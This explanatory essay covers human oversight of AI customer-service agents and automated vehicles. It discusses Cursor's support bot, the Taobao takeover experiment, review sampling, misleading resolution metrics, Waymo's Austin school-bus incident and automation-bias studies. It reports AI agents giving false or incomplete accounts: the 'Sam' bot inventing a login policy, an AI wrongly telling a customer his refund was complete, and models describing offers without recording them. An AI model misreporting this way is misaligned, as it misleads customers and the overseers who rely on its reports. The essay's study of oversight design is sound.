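Checks on a customer-service AI's actions don't stop it from making false statements, as the company behind the coding assistant Cursor found out in April 2025. Customers noticed that Cursor logged them out whenever they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

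Cursor's customer-service AI, Sam, cited a company policy that did not exist. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and people reported canceling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, apologized for the "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out. Cursor now labels the AI's emails as AI-generated.

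Cursor's checks, if it had any, didn't stop the email. Requiring approval for tool use or payments wouldn't have stopped it either, because the AI used no tools and moved no money. Customers couldn't tell that the answer was wrong, because a software company might well limit each subscription to one device. The email also answered the question fully and politely, so a supervisor glancing at it would have seen nothing unusual.

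A worker approving the AI's drafts could have caught the error, but only by knowing or looking up the real login policy. A cheaper defense is a monitor that lets the AI state a rule only if it can cite a passage in the company's policy text. That would have blocked Sam's email, because no such passage existed. It would also send more cases to people, because policy texts have many gaps.

The customers' messages were also evidence of a fault in the product. If a dozen people complain about the same new problem in one day, staff should hear about it, even if the AI has an answer for each of them.

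### Watching several conversations at once

A supervisor can follow open chats on a screen, give the AI instructions that the customer can't see, or take over a conversation. Software usually moves chats that seem to be going badly to the top of the screen.

The pace of chats makes live supervision difficult. In the Taobao experiment, workers sent about 12 messages in a chat lasting just under eight minutes. At that pace, a supervisor watching ten AI conversations would see a new message from the AI every four seconds, and probably more often, because a service AI is likely to reply faster than a person. The supervisor can't check that many messages against a refund policy, so they depend on the software to flag the right chats. By the time they open a flagged chat, the customer has usually read the bad message.

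Switching between chats also has drawbacks. Taobao's workers typically handled two or three chats at once and spent 39% of an average chat in other conversations. Longer absences were correlated with lower ratings and more repeat contacts, but may not have caused them. Those workers wrote the replies themselves, whereas a supervisor who opens an AI's chat in the middle has to read it from the beginning while the customer waits. Alibaba has since run a separate field experiment with workers who supervise its AI.

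An airline can make supervision easier by delaying certain messages. If it held the AI's refusals of claims over $200 for 60 seconds, a supervisor would have time to stop a wrong one, and few passengers would notice the wait.

### Taking over

The passenger isn't satisfied with $280 and asks for a person. The simplest setting transfers her immediately. Salesforce's voice AI can also delay the transfer until she has given her email address or the AI has opened a case. Those steps save the worker time, but a frustrated caller may hang up at any of them.

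Twilio (2026), which sells communications software, describes how its own product handles the transfer. The passenger stays in the same chat window. The software passes on the reason for the transfer and identifiers for the conversation and the customer, and the worker sees a summary written by AI. The software also disconnects the AI's automatic replies, since otherwise the passenger might get two answers to each message.

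A useful handover contains more than a summary. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes the full chat, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for the transfer. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) organizes the material into facts, commitments, prior actions and remaining work, although its tests used AI models, not people, as the receivers. For this passenger, a combined version might contain the following:

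| Item | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| What she wants | The whole $400 |
| Confirmed facts | The airline moved her flight by five hours. The fee was $280 and the seat $120 |
| Unconfirmed claims | She says someone told her by phone that the seat would be free |
| Actions so far | A worker cut the refund to $280, and the airline has paid it |
| Promises | Before that, the AI told her she would get "the full amount back" |
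| Requests still on hold | None |
| Reason for the transfer | She rejected the $280 and asked for a person |
| What remains | Find the phone call and decide about the $120 |

The AI's promise to the customer is the item most likely to be missing from a handover, and a worker who doesn't know about it will seem to be going back on the airline's word. A log of the tools the AI used may not include the promise. In tests of a simulated service outage, *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that models sometimes described an offer to the customer without using the tool that records it. The software that writes the handover therefore has to check the conversation itself for promises.

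Requests still on hold are easy to overlook too. If the $280 refund had still been waiting for approval, the new worker might have paid it by hand, and a colleague might then have approved the original request, paying the customer twice. Taking over a conversation should cancel any requests on hold or assign them to the person who takes over.

A worker who receives all this may not take it in. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) notes that Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce all pass on the conversation or can add a summary, but that none of the documentation shows whether the receiving worker understood it. A simple test is for the worker to begin by restating the case, so that the passenger can correct any errors in the summary: "You've had $280 back, and you'd like the $120 for the seat as well because we told you it was free. Is that right?"

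### When no worker is free

If the passenger asks for a person at 11 p.m. and nobody is available, the AI should say so, give her a realistic time for an answer and leave the $120 undecided. While she waits, it can ask, for example, when she made the phone call so that a worker can find the recording.

A request waiting for approval must not be decided by default. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that pauses sensitive actions until someone approves them, but an operator can also configure it to approve them automatically. An airline under pressure might be tempted to use that setting overnight, and its approval limit would then protect it only during office hours.

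Silence shouldn't count as a refusal either. Twilio's software marks a conversation as inactive and then closed after periods that the company using it chooses. If those periods are shorter than the wait in the queue, the passenger's case could close while she is still waiting, and the airline's statistics might show it as a conversation that needed no worker.

Facts can also change overnight. By morning, the passenger may have had her bank reverse the charge, and approving the old request would then pay her twice, so the software should check the charge again just before it pays. A worker who starts the day with 80 waiting cases shouldn't just take the oldest first. If the $400 has pushed a passenger over her card's limit while she is abroad, she needs an answer sooner than someone who can wait until Friday.

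### Checking a sample afterward

Someone who reviews finished conversations has time to check the policy and the customer's record, unlike a supervisor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this kind of review for human staff at the software company. Managers met each worker weekly but could give feedback on only a small fraction of the conversations. Short of time, they often just pointed out a weak number, such as slow handling, without explaining how to improve it.

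Reviewers who read a random sample of conversations are more likely to catch an error the more often it occurs. If they read a random share s of all conversations and the AI has given the same wrong answer to n customers, the chance that they see it at least once is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With a 2% sample, they have a 33% chance of seeing an answer that went to 20 customers and a 95% chance if it went to 150. A small sample therefore protects reasonably well against common errors but poorly against new ones, such as an invented policy, which can cause harm within a week, before many reviewers would have seen it.

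The airline can improve its odds of finding mistakes by also reading every conversation of certain risky kinds, such as those where the AI refused money or stated a rule without looking it up. It still needs the random sample, which can catch kinds of problems nobody has thought of.

A reviewer can also find problems that affect other customers. Someone who reads the $400 dispute might ask why the airline charged a change fee on a flight it had moved. If the booking system doesn't check for that, every passenger who changed away from that flight paid the fee, and most of them never complained. The airline should refund them all and fix the booking system, which is far more valuable than improving the reply to one passenger.

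### When a good score hides customers who gave up

Many companies judge a service AI by the share of conversations it closes without a worker. This share is easy to measure and directly related to wage costs, but it can include conversations the customer gave up on as well as those in which the AI solved the problem.

Suppose two airlines each get 1,000 requests. The first airline's AI closes 800 without a worker but solves 520 of them. The second airline's AI closes 650 and solves 600. If workers solve 90% of the remaining requests, the first airline solves 700 problems and the second solves 915. A dashboard that shows only the share closed by AI would make the first airline look better, at 80% against 65%.

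A company can raise the share of conversations not transferred to staff without improving its service, by making staff harder to reach. Salesforce lists fewer transfers among the benefits of adding conditions that must be met before a handover. Transfers can fall because the AI settles more cases or because customers give up when it asks for their email address.

One Cursor customer, Melanie Warrick, told Goldman that she reported an error that wouldn't clear and got the same canned reply several times, probably from an AI. She stopped using the product. A count of conversations closed without a worker could have included each of those replies as a success. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reports Truell's later claim that AI handles 80% of support tickets from Cursor's own employees, but that percentage alone doesn't show how many problems were solved.

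Other measures reveal more, and each has its own blind spot:

| Measure | What it reveals | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat contacts about the same problem | Problems the first conversation didn't solve | Customers who never come back |
| Requests for a person that never reached one | Barriers to a handover | Customers who don't ask |
| Ratings | How customers felt about the conversation | Most customers, and pleasant wrong answers |
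| Accuracy in a random sample | Wrong answers that nobody complained about | Problems outside the conversation |
| A question to the customer a week later | Customers who gave up | People who don't reply |
| Cancellations and card disputes after a closed chat | Customers who took the problem elsewhere | Those who just accepted the loss |

At Alibaba, 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, even though a human worker took part in every chat. Only about 15% of chats got a rating. The AI suggestions raised ratings but did not change the rate of repeat contacts, so a company that looked only at ratings would have concluded that it was solving more problems.

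Repeat contacts should include every channel, since a passenger who gives up on the chat may telephone the next day. But even a complete count would miss people who, like Warrick, have stopped trying, so a company has to ask passengers directly. An airline could pick 200 closed conversations at random each week and ask those passengers a few days later whether the problem was solved. If all of them replied and 50 said no, the true share of unsolved problems would be about 25%, give or take six points. Many won't reply, though, and those who gave up in anger may be the least likely to. A worker can check some of the cases without a reply in the records, for example to see whether the $400 charge is still there.

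## What a field experiment at Alibaba found about human takeover

In August 2024, Alibaba ran a randomized experiment on human takeover of AI customer-service chats on Taobao. Wang and colleagues, who published the results in May 2026, found that takeover worked well when the AI couldn't handle a problem, but badly when the customer was already angry. Most of the dissatisfaction, however, came from chats that no worker took over.

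### How the experiment worked

The AI in this experiment wrote to customers itself, unlike the one in Alibaba's earlier study, which suggested replies to workers. It inferred the customer's problem from the order and past chats, asked follow-up questions and then followed one of Alibaba's standard procedures. Taobao introduced it in May 2024, according to *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, where Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, teaches.

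The experiment covered 647 of Taobao's 38,000 customer-service workers, 302 of whom were randomly assigned to supervise the AI. Software classified 5.8% of chats as standard cases that the AI could try, and more than half of these were about payments. The supervising workers watched the AI handle the standard cases and answered their other customers as usual. The other 345 workers answered all their customers themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats.

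Two programs monitored each of the AI's chats, and either could transfer a chat to the worker, who then had to finish it. One checked whether the customer had moved on to a problem the AI couldn't handle. Wang and colleagues call this kind of transfer a technical escalation. The other looked for wording that suggested frustration or doubts about who was answering, and they call a transfer for these reasons an emotional escalation. Workers could also step in before either program transferred the chat.

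To measure the AI's effect, the researchers compared changes over time. Suppose the supervising workers' average rating fell from 3.5 in early August to 3.2 after they got the AI, while the other workers' rating fell from 3.6 to 3.5. Something unrelated, such as a delivery backlog, probably took 0.1 off everyone, so the AI's effect would be a fall of 0.2. The real results looked like this:

| | Standard cases | All other chats | Everything together |
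| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of chats | 5.8% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Rating out of 5 | −0.412 | +0.091 | No significant change |

On standard cases, customers got faster answers but liked them less. Whether the AI solved as many problems is less certain than it looks in the table. Repeat contacts on these chats rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error running from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

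### Four ways a chat could go

The average for standard cases combines chats that the AI finished alone with chats that a worker took over. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues matched each AI chat with one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start, which produced 11,069 pairs. The paired chats involved the same kind of problem, similar customers and workers with similar records, and the customers sounded about equally annoyed and urgent in their first messages. The figures below show how the AI chats differed from the chats they were paired with.

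| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.858 |

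The published figures for duration are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small. In ordinary percentages, the chats that the AI finished alone were about 48% shorter, and those with an emotional escalation were about 50% longer.

The sorting software judged only 5.8% of chats suitable for the AI, and a worker had to finish almost two-thirds of those. The AI would therefore have settled about 2% of a worker's chats by itself.

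Technical escalations are the experiment's best evidence that human help on request can work. When the AI failed and a worker took over, customers rated the service as highly as if a person had answered from the start. They came back no more often, but their chats were about a fifth longer.

### Why takeover failed with angry customers

Emotional escalations came late in the chat. Judging by the published averages, the AI had nearly seven exchanges with the customer before the worker arrived, compared with about three in technical escalations and between three and four when the worker stepped in unprompted. By the time of an emotional escalation, the customer's messages had become much more negative. These chats were also longer, and the AI's failed attempts made up most of the extra length, because the worker's part was no longer than usual.

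A change of subject can be obvious from a single message, but frustration takes longer to show, and many people stay polite even when the conversation isn't helping them. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a customer wrote that he had paid 653 and got back only 598. The AI apologized, then told him the refund had gone through and there was no issue. After the customer asked two more questions, a worker found that the refund had left out a service fee and arranged to pay the rest.

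That customer never scored above 2 on the researchers' five-point scale of negative emotion. An alarm based on anger would have had little to detect, although his second message contained the two amounts that didn't match.

The workers also did less after taking over. The researchers used a language model to score what each worker wrote from that point on. Two trained assistants also scored a sample, and their scores matched the model's more than 90% of the time.

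| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Unprompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker's messages | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Asking for information (1–3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1–3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats where the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Empathy (1–3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

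Workers were as sympathetic to angry customers as to anyone else, but made less effort to fix their problems. In the Tuck School of Business article, Lu attributes this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will matter. Workers know that angry customers are rarely won over, so they save their energy for other customers.

That is plausible, but chat records can't show what a worker was thinking, and most of the differences are small. Some arise because the worker who takes over has less to ask a customer who has already spent seven exchanges giving order numbers and screenshots. Some complaints also have no good answer. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment, with 138 workers and over 250,000 conversations, in which AI suggestions barely improved the mood of customers with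 repeat complaints. Their complaints came from recurring faults, such as delivery problems, which no message could fix.

The slower replies are especially weak evidence of reduced effort. In the same experiment, customers transferred to a worker after a chatbot failed suspected they were still talking to a bot when the worker replied very quickly. Slower replies improved their mood. A worker taking over from an AI might therefore do well to spend a few more seconds writing a first message that shows they have read the chat.

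### How far the comparison can be trusted

The researchers randomly assigned the AI to workers, but not emotional escalations to chats. They sorted the chats by whether they ended in an escalation, which happened after the chats began, and pairing chats by their first messages can't fully correct for this.

Suppose 10 in every 100 customers with a payment problem lose their temper, whoever answers. The monitor puts the ten angry customers from the AI's chats in a separate group. The chats they are matched with come from all those that began the same way with a human worker, and 90% of those customers stay calm. The angry group would then give much worse ratings than the matched group even if the AI and the takeover had no effect. Some of the 0.928-point gap must come from this difference in temper, and nobody can tell how much.

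The workers' unprompted takeovers have a similar problem. Workers may have picked the chats they thought they could save, which would make early takeover look more effective than it is, or the hardest ones, which would make it look less effective. The ratings gap between these takeovers and the emotional escalations is also small enough, at about 0.4 points, to be due to chance. The gap in repeat contacts, about nine percentage points, is too large to be due to chance, so the case for early takeover rests mainly on repeat contacts.

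An experiment could settle the matter. When the monitor detected the first mild sign of annoyance, software could randomly choose whether to call the worker at once or let the AI continue until the usual alarm. Any difference between the groups would then come from the timing.

The ratings are also limited because customers rated only 17% of chats. Overall, that share was about the same with and without the AI. But the rate was 23% among the emotional escalations and their partners, compared with about 16% where nobody took over, so the average rating gives angry customers too much weight.

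### The chats nobody took over

Selection is a much weaker explanation for the AI's low ratings in chats it finished alone. These chats had gone well enough that no alarm went off and no supervisor became concerned, so selection should have raised their ratings. Customers still rated them 0.858 points lower than similar chats with a person, nearly as large a drop as in the emotional escalations. Because there were four times as many of these chats, they account for about two-thirds of the total loss in ratings on standard cases.

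Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI's manner, since these customers didn't come back more often than those who had talked to a person. Two other studies fit that explanation. The University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot made customers react worse by expressing empathy after a service failure. In *When customers know it's AI*, people judged identical replies to complaints about food deliveries. They accepted an AI's reply in routine cases but found its human-like language inauthentic in emotional ones, especially once they knew an AI had written it.

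Manner may not fully explain this pattern, because a customer who gives up doesn't come back either. Either way, better takeovers wouldn't have helped these customers. An airline that found the same pattern would have to change how its AI writes or offer a person more readily to passengers who show no sign of wanting one.

### Why the other chats improved

Supervising workers also got slightly higher ratings from customers the AI never served, and finished those chats slightly faster. The researchers suggest that when the AI is writing one of a worker's open chats, the worker can concentrate on the others. When supervising workers handled a chat themselves, they spent 6 fewer seconds of it in other chats, out of an average of about 213.

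Six seconds seems too little to explain the whole gain. AI chats were so rare that probably only about a fifth of the other chats overlapped with one. If only those chats benefited, their ratings would have had to rise by more than 0.4 points, as much as ratings fell in standard cases. The estimated gain is 0.091 points, with a margin of error from about 0.03 to 0.16, and the true gain is probably near the lower end.

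The small gain matters because it applies to 94% of chats. Out of 1,000 chats, the 58 standard cases would lose about 24 rating points in total, while the other 942 would gain about 86. At the low end of the margin of error, the 942 would still gain about 24, enough to cancel the loss.

### What other field studies found

The AI in the experiment dates from 2024, and a current model would misunderstand fewer customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports on five newer service AIs at Nubank, a digital bank. The paper uses a net promoter score, which is based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the service and runs from −100 to 100.

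| What the AI handles | Gain over the earlier AI or other control | Gap to expert staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managing cards | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Explaining products | +12.3 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 |
| Overdue debt | +40 | −23.6 |

The AI now does nearly as well as staff on simple card questions but still does much worse on debt, where customers are likely to be worried or ashamed. The comparison probably makes the AI look slightly better than it is, since Nubank's staff receive the cases that the AI couldn't settle.

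For card delivery, later versions of Nubank's AI could detect frustration and pass the customer to a person early, as the Taobao results suggest doing. Nubank also made other improvements, such as letting the AI send a replacement card, so we don't know how much early transfer helped. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can always raise its AI's score by giving angry customers to staff. Nubank's AI did more than transfer angry customers, because the share of delivery problems it solved without staff rose by 29 percentage points at the same time.

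The cleanest test of whether a person can recover from an AI's bad start comes from debt collection. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and human callers after that, and others to human callers throughout. Every borrower in the first group moved to a human caller on day six, regardless of mood, so selection can't explain the result.

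By day five, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers. Five days after people took over, the gap was down to 2 points, and by day 30 it was 0.8. It barely changed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments. When the first contact came from a weak human caller, such as someone new to the job, the harm to repayment disappeared within days.

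Human callers therefore recovered most, but not quite all, of what the AI had lost. The effect sizes may not apply to current customer-service AI, because these AI callers dated from about 2021, spoke by phone, and collected debts rather than solving customers' problems. Still, the remaining loss is hard to explain if a takeover simply resets the relationship.

Some evidence points the other way. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomized experiments, also in loan collection, in which AI callers were more accurate than staff at displaying the emotions they were instructed to show. When the instructions suited the borrower, such as being friendly to someone only slightly late, the AI callers collected 49% to 94% more than staff did. When the instructions were unsuitable, the AI callers did worse than staff because they followed them anyway. The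 borrowers didn't know they were talking to an AI, which may explain part of its success.

### Catching the problem earlier

The obvious remedy for late takeover is a more sensitive alarm, an idea that predates current service AI. *Time to Transfer* (2020) described software that follows a conversation and predicts when a chatbot should hand over to a person, based on the customer's mood and signs that the chatbot is failing.

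Mild frustration is hard to recognize, though. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), automated and human raters agreed in 76% to 92% of cases on objective criteria but in only about 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration. Wang and colleagues reached 87% agreement on customers' mood after refining their definitions and giving the model examples. Even with that accuracy, a more sensitive alarm will go off by mistake more often.

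At Taobao, calling a worker too early would probably have mainly wasted the worker's time, since customers in technical escalations were as happy as if a person had answered from the start. An airline could also have its monitor look for lack of progress, such as a passenger asking the same question twice or giving an amount that doesn't match the booking record. Either check would have caught the missing refund before the customer had reason to get angry.

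### Specialists or mixed roles

An alarm is little help if the worker who gets it is busy with two other customers. Wang and colleagues discuss having specialists supervise only the AI's chats, so they could step in sooner. But specialists might lose touch with ordinary customer problems over time, and they would spend their days with people the AI had already annoyed. "Who wants that?" Lu asks, and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for those who do the job.

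Mixed roles like those in the experiment keep workers in practice and may preserve the gain on their other chats. But they give workers little practice at taking over chats with angry customers. The 302 supervising workers had about 38 AI chats each over the 17 days, and only about three of those ended in an emotional escalation. Their apparent lack of effort may partly have been inexperience.

The experiment compared mixed roles only with having no AI, so the advantages of specialists are still a guess. The better choice probably depends on what share of chats the AI handles. At 5.8%, the gain on everything else outweighs the loss on standard cases. If both effects stayed the same size per chat, the loss would exceed the gain once the AI handled more than about 18% of chats, and many companies' service AI handles well over that share. But the gain might also grow as the AI took over more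 of the workers' chats.

An airline whose AI handles most of its chats could have workers take turns supervising it. Each worker would spend a few hours a day only supervising and the rest helping their own passengers. They would see enough angry passengers to get better at helping them, without facing them all day. The airline could easily test this against using permanent specialists by randomly assigning workers to each arrangement and counting how many passengers had to write again.

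## How the human check itself fails

A person who gets a question in time can still answer it wrongly, and the system may then act on that answer. In the clearest public example, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026, requested help, and drove on because of the wrong answer it received.

### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, the bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were strobing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, gives the order of events after that:

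1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
4. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Nobody was hurt. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. That is plausible, but the NTSB reports only the order of events. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) also overstates the NTSB's findings. The assistant's answer was wrong, but the NTSB hasn't yet determined why, or the probable cause of the incident.

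Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American driver's license and whether a slow connection caused the error. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the error. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, because the stop arms stayed out for the whole exchange.

The office also asked why the car followed the advice despite the companies' assurances, and that question is harder to answer. This car had stopped for the bus by itself, so it presumably had some evidence that the signals were on, but one word from a person outweighed that evidence.

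The car could instead have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose it was 90% sure that the signals were active, and assistants get such questions wrong 1% of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, assistants would wrongly answer "No" for 9 of the 900 buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" for 99 of the other 100. So 9 of the 108 "No" answers, about 8%, would be wrong, which is far too many for a car to pass a loading school bus because of a single "No".

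### The recall that came before it

Waymo already had a problem with school buses that had a different cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what others would do, it sometimes misidentified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The first known case was on September 22. Claims Journal reports that in a later case, a Waymo stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

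Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17, and on December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district wrote on November 20 that it had recorded five more violations since November 5. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads while buses were running, and Waymo refused. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24.

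The fix was for the car to stay put even if it seemed to be in the way. It couldn't have prevented the January 12 error if the car moved because a person had told it the signals were off.

Investigators have published little about causes since then. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports that the NTSB added a March 25 pass to its investigation. NHTSA is still examining whether the fix worked. Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), which is encouraging, although the period includes the summer vacation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final NTSB report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

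Human drivers often break this law. Cameras on Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or very roughly 3,500 by mid-January, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.7% of them. If Waymos made up less than 0.7% of the traffic around school buses, they did worse than average. Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying this rule. Both could be right, since Waymo's cars had hit nobody in these incidents.

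### What might have gone wrong in Michigan

Shi and colleagues divide a remote operator's work into sensing, planning and acting, and an error can occur at any stage. The assistant may have missed the signals, since strobing lights are dark part of the time and a stop arm is small on a screen. The assistant may have seen them but misjudged what they meant for a car on the other side of the street, or may have known the right answer and clicked the wrong button.

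The question's wording may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and doesn't mention stop arms. An assistant who saw the bus and the arms but no lit lamps could have answered "No" in good faith. The car could not have distinguished that answer from a "No" meaning that the vehicle wasn't a school bus.

In January 2024, a Waymo drove through a red light after remote staff gave it an incorrect command. Koopman writes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that a moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported.

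Two known cases are too few to establish an error rate, and the companies don't publish one. Most of the data on why people make such mistakes therefore comes from other jobs.

### Watching when almost nothing happens

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

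Lisanne Bainbridge built on this result in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch for rare failures and deal with them. But people are bad at watching a process in which little happens, and they lose skills they seldom use. Operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, so the most reliable systems may require the most operator training.

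Newer evidence supports her point about skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

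The best-known failure of this kind in a self-driving car happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and looked up about a second before the crash.

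At 44 mph, the car covered about 110 m in those 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard could have stopped in less than 60 m. The driver might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. Its managers could review video of drivers but rarely did.

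The specialists in Waymo's freeway test cars have this kind of job, and so does an airline supervisor who watches ten chats at once, but Waymo's remote assistants don't.

People also miss rare errors when they look at every case. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. A service worker who reviews refunds proposed by an AI that is nearly always right is also looking for rare errors.

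A better AI can still leave the airline with fewer errors. If workers missed errors at those rates, an AI that got 10% of 10,000 refunds wrong would leave 160 errors after review, and one that got 1% wrong would leave 30. But with the better AI, workers would catch only 70 errors instead of 840 for the same amount of work.

### Agreeing with the machine

Suggestions from an automated aid change what people notice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this on students monitoring gauges in a simulated flight. Students without an aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered. Students with an aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. They also followed the aid's recommendations about 65% of the time when the gauges contradicted them.

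Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to make them reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with a rating that supposedly came from an AI and was sometimes wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists' own ratings were correct.

| Radiologists | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
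| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Taobao's workers similarly used the AI's suggestions almost as often when the diagnosis was wrong as when it was right. If an airline's AI gets 500 of 10,000 refunds wrong and its workers miss errors as often as the most experienced radiologists did, about 270 of the errors will go through. That comparison is loose, since rating an X-ray is harder than checking a fee against a policy.

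The effort of disagreeing also affects what reviewers accept. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for images. Those who had to correct every error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. An approval screen has the same flaw if approving takes one click but refusing requires a written reason. Participants in the study who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

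Over-trust in this sense doesn't explain the Austin error well, because the car didn't suggest an answer and the assistant effectively overruled its decision to stop. The error better fits Koopman's worry about assistants who have heard that the car is safer than a human driver and that they are only giving it advice. An assistant who believes the car will reject a bad answer has less reason to double-check, while the car may be relying on the assistant.

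### Arriving cold

Bainbridge noted that control-room operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A remote assistant has only seconds to do this, and Koopman lists this lack of time among the main risks of remote assistance.

In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how quickly people take in a road scene. They showed 34 people animated traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a map and estimate their relative speeds. Placement improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

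A few seconds may be enough to check whether a stop arm is out, since that doesn't require a picture of the whole street. That is probably too little time to judge whether a gap in traffic is safe, so it makes sense that Waymo leaves that judgment to the car.

Remote driving demands more because the person also has to get used to controlling the vehicle. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control from automation.

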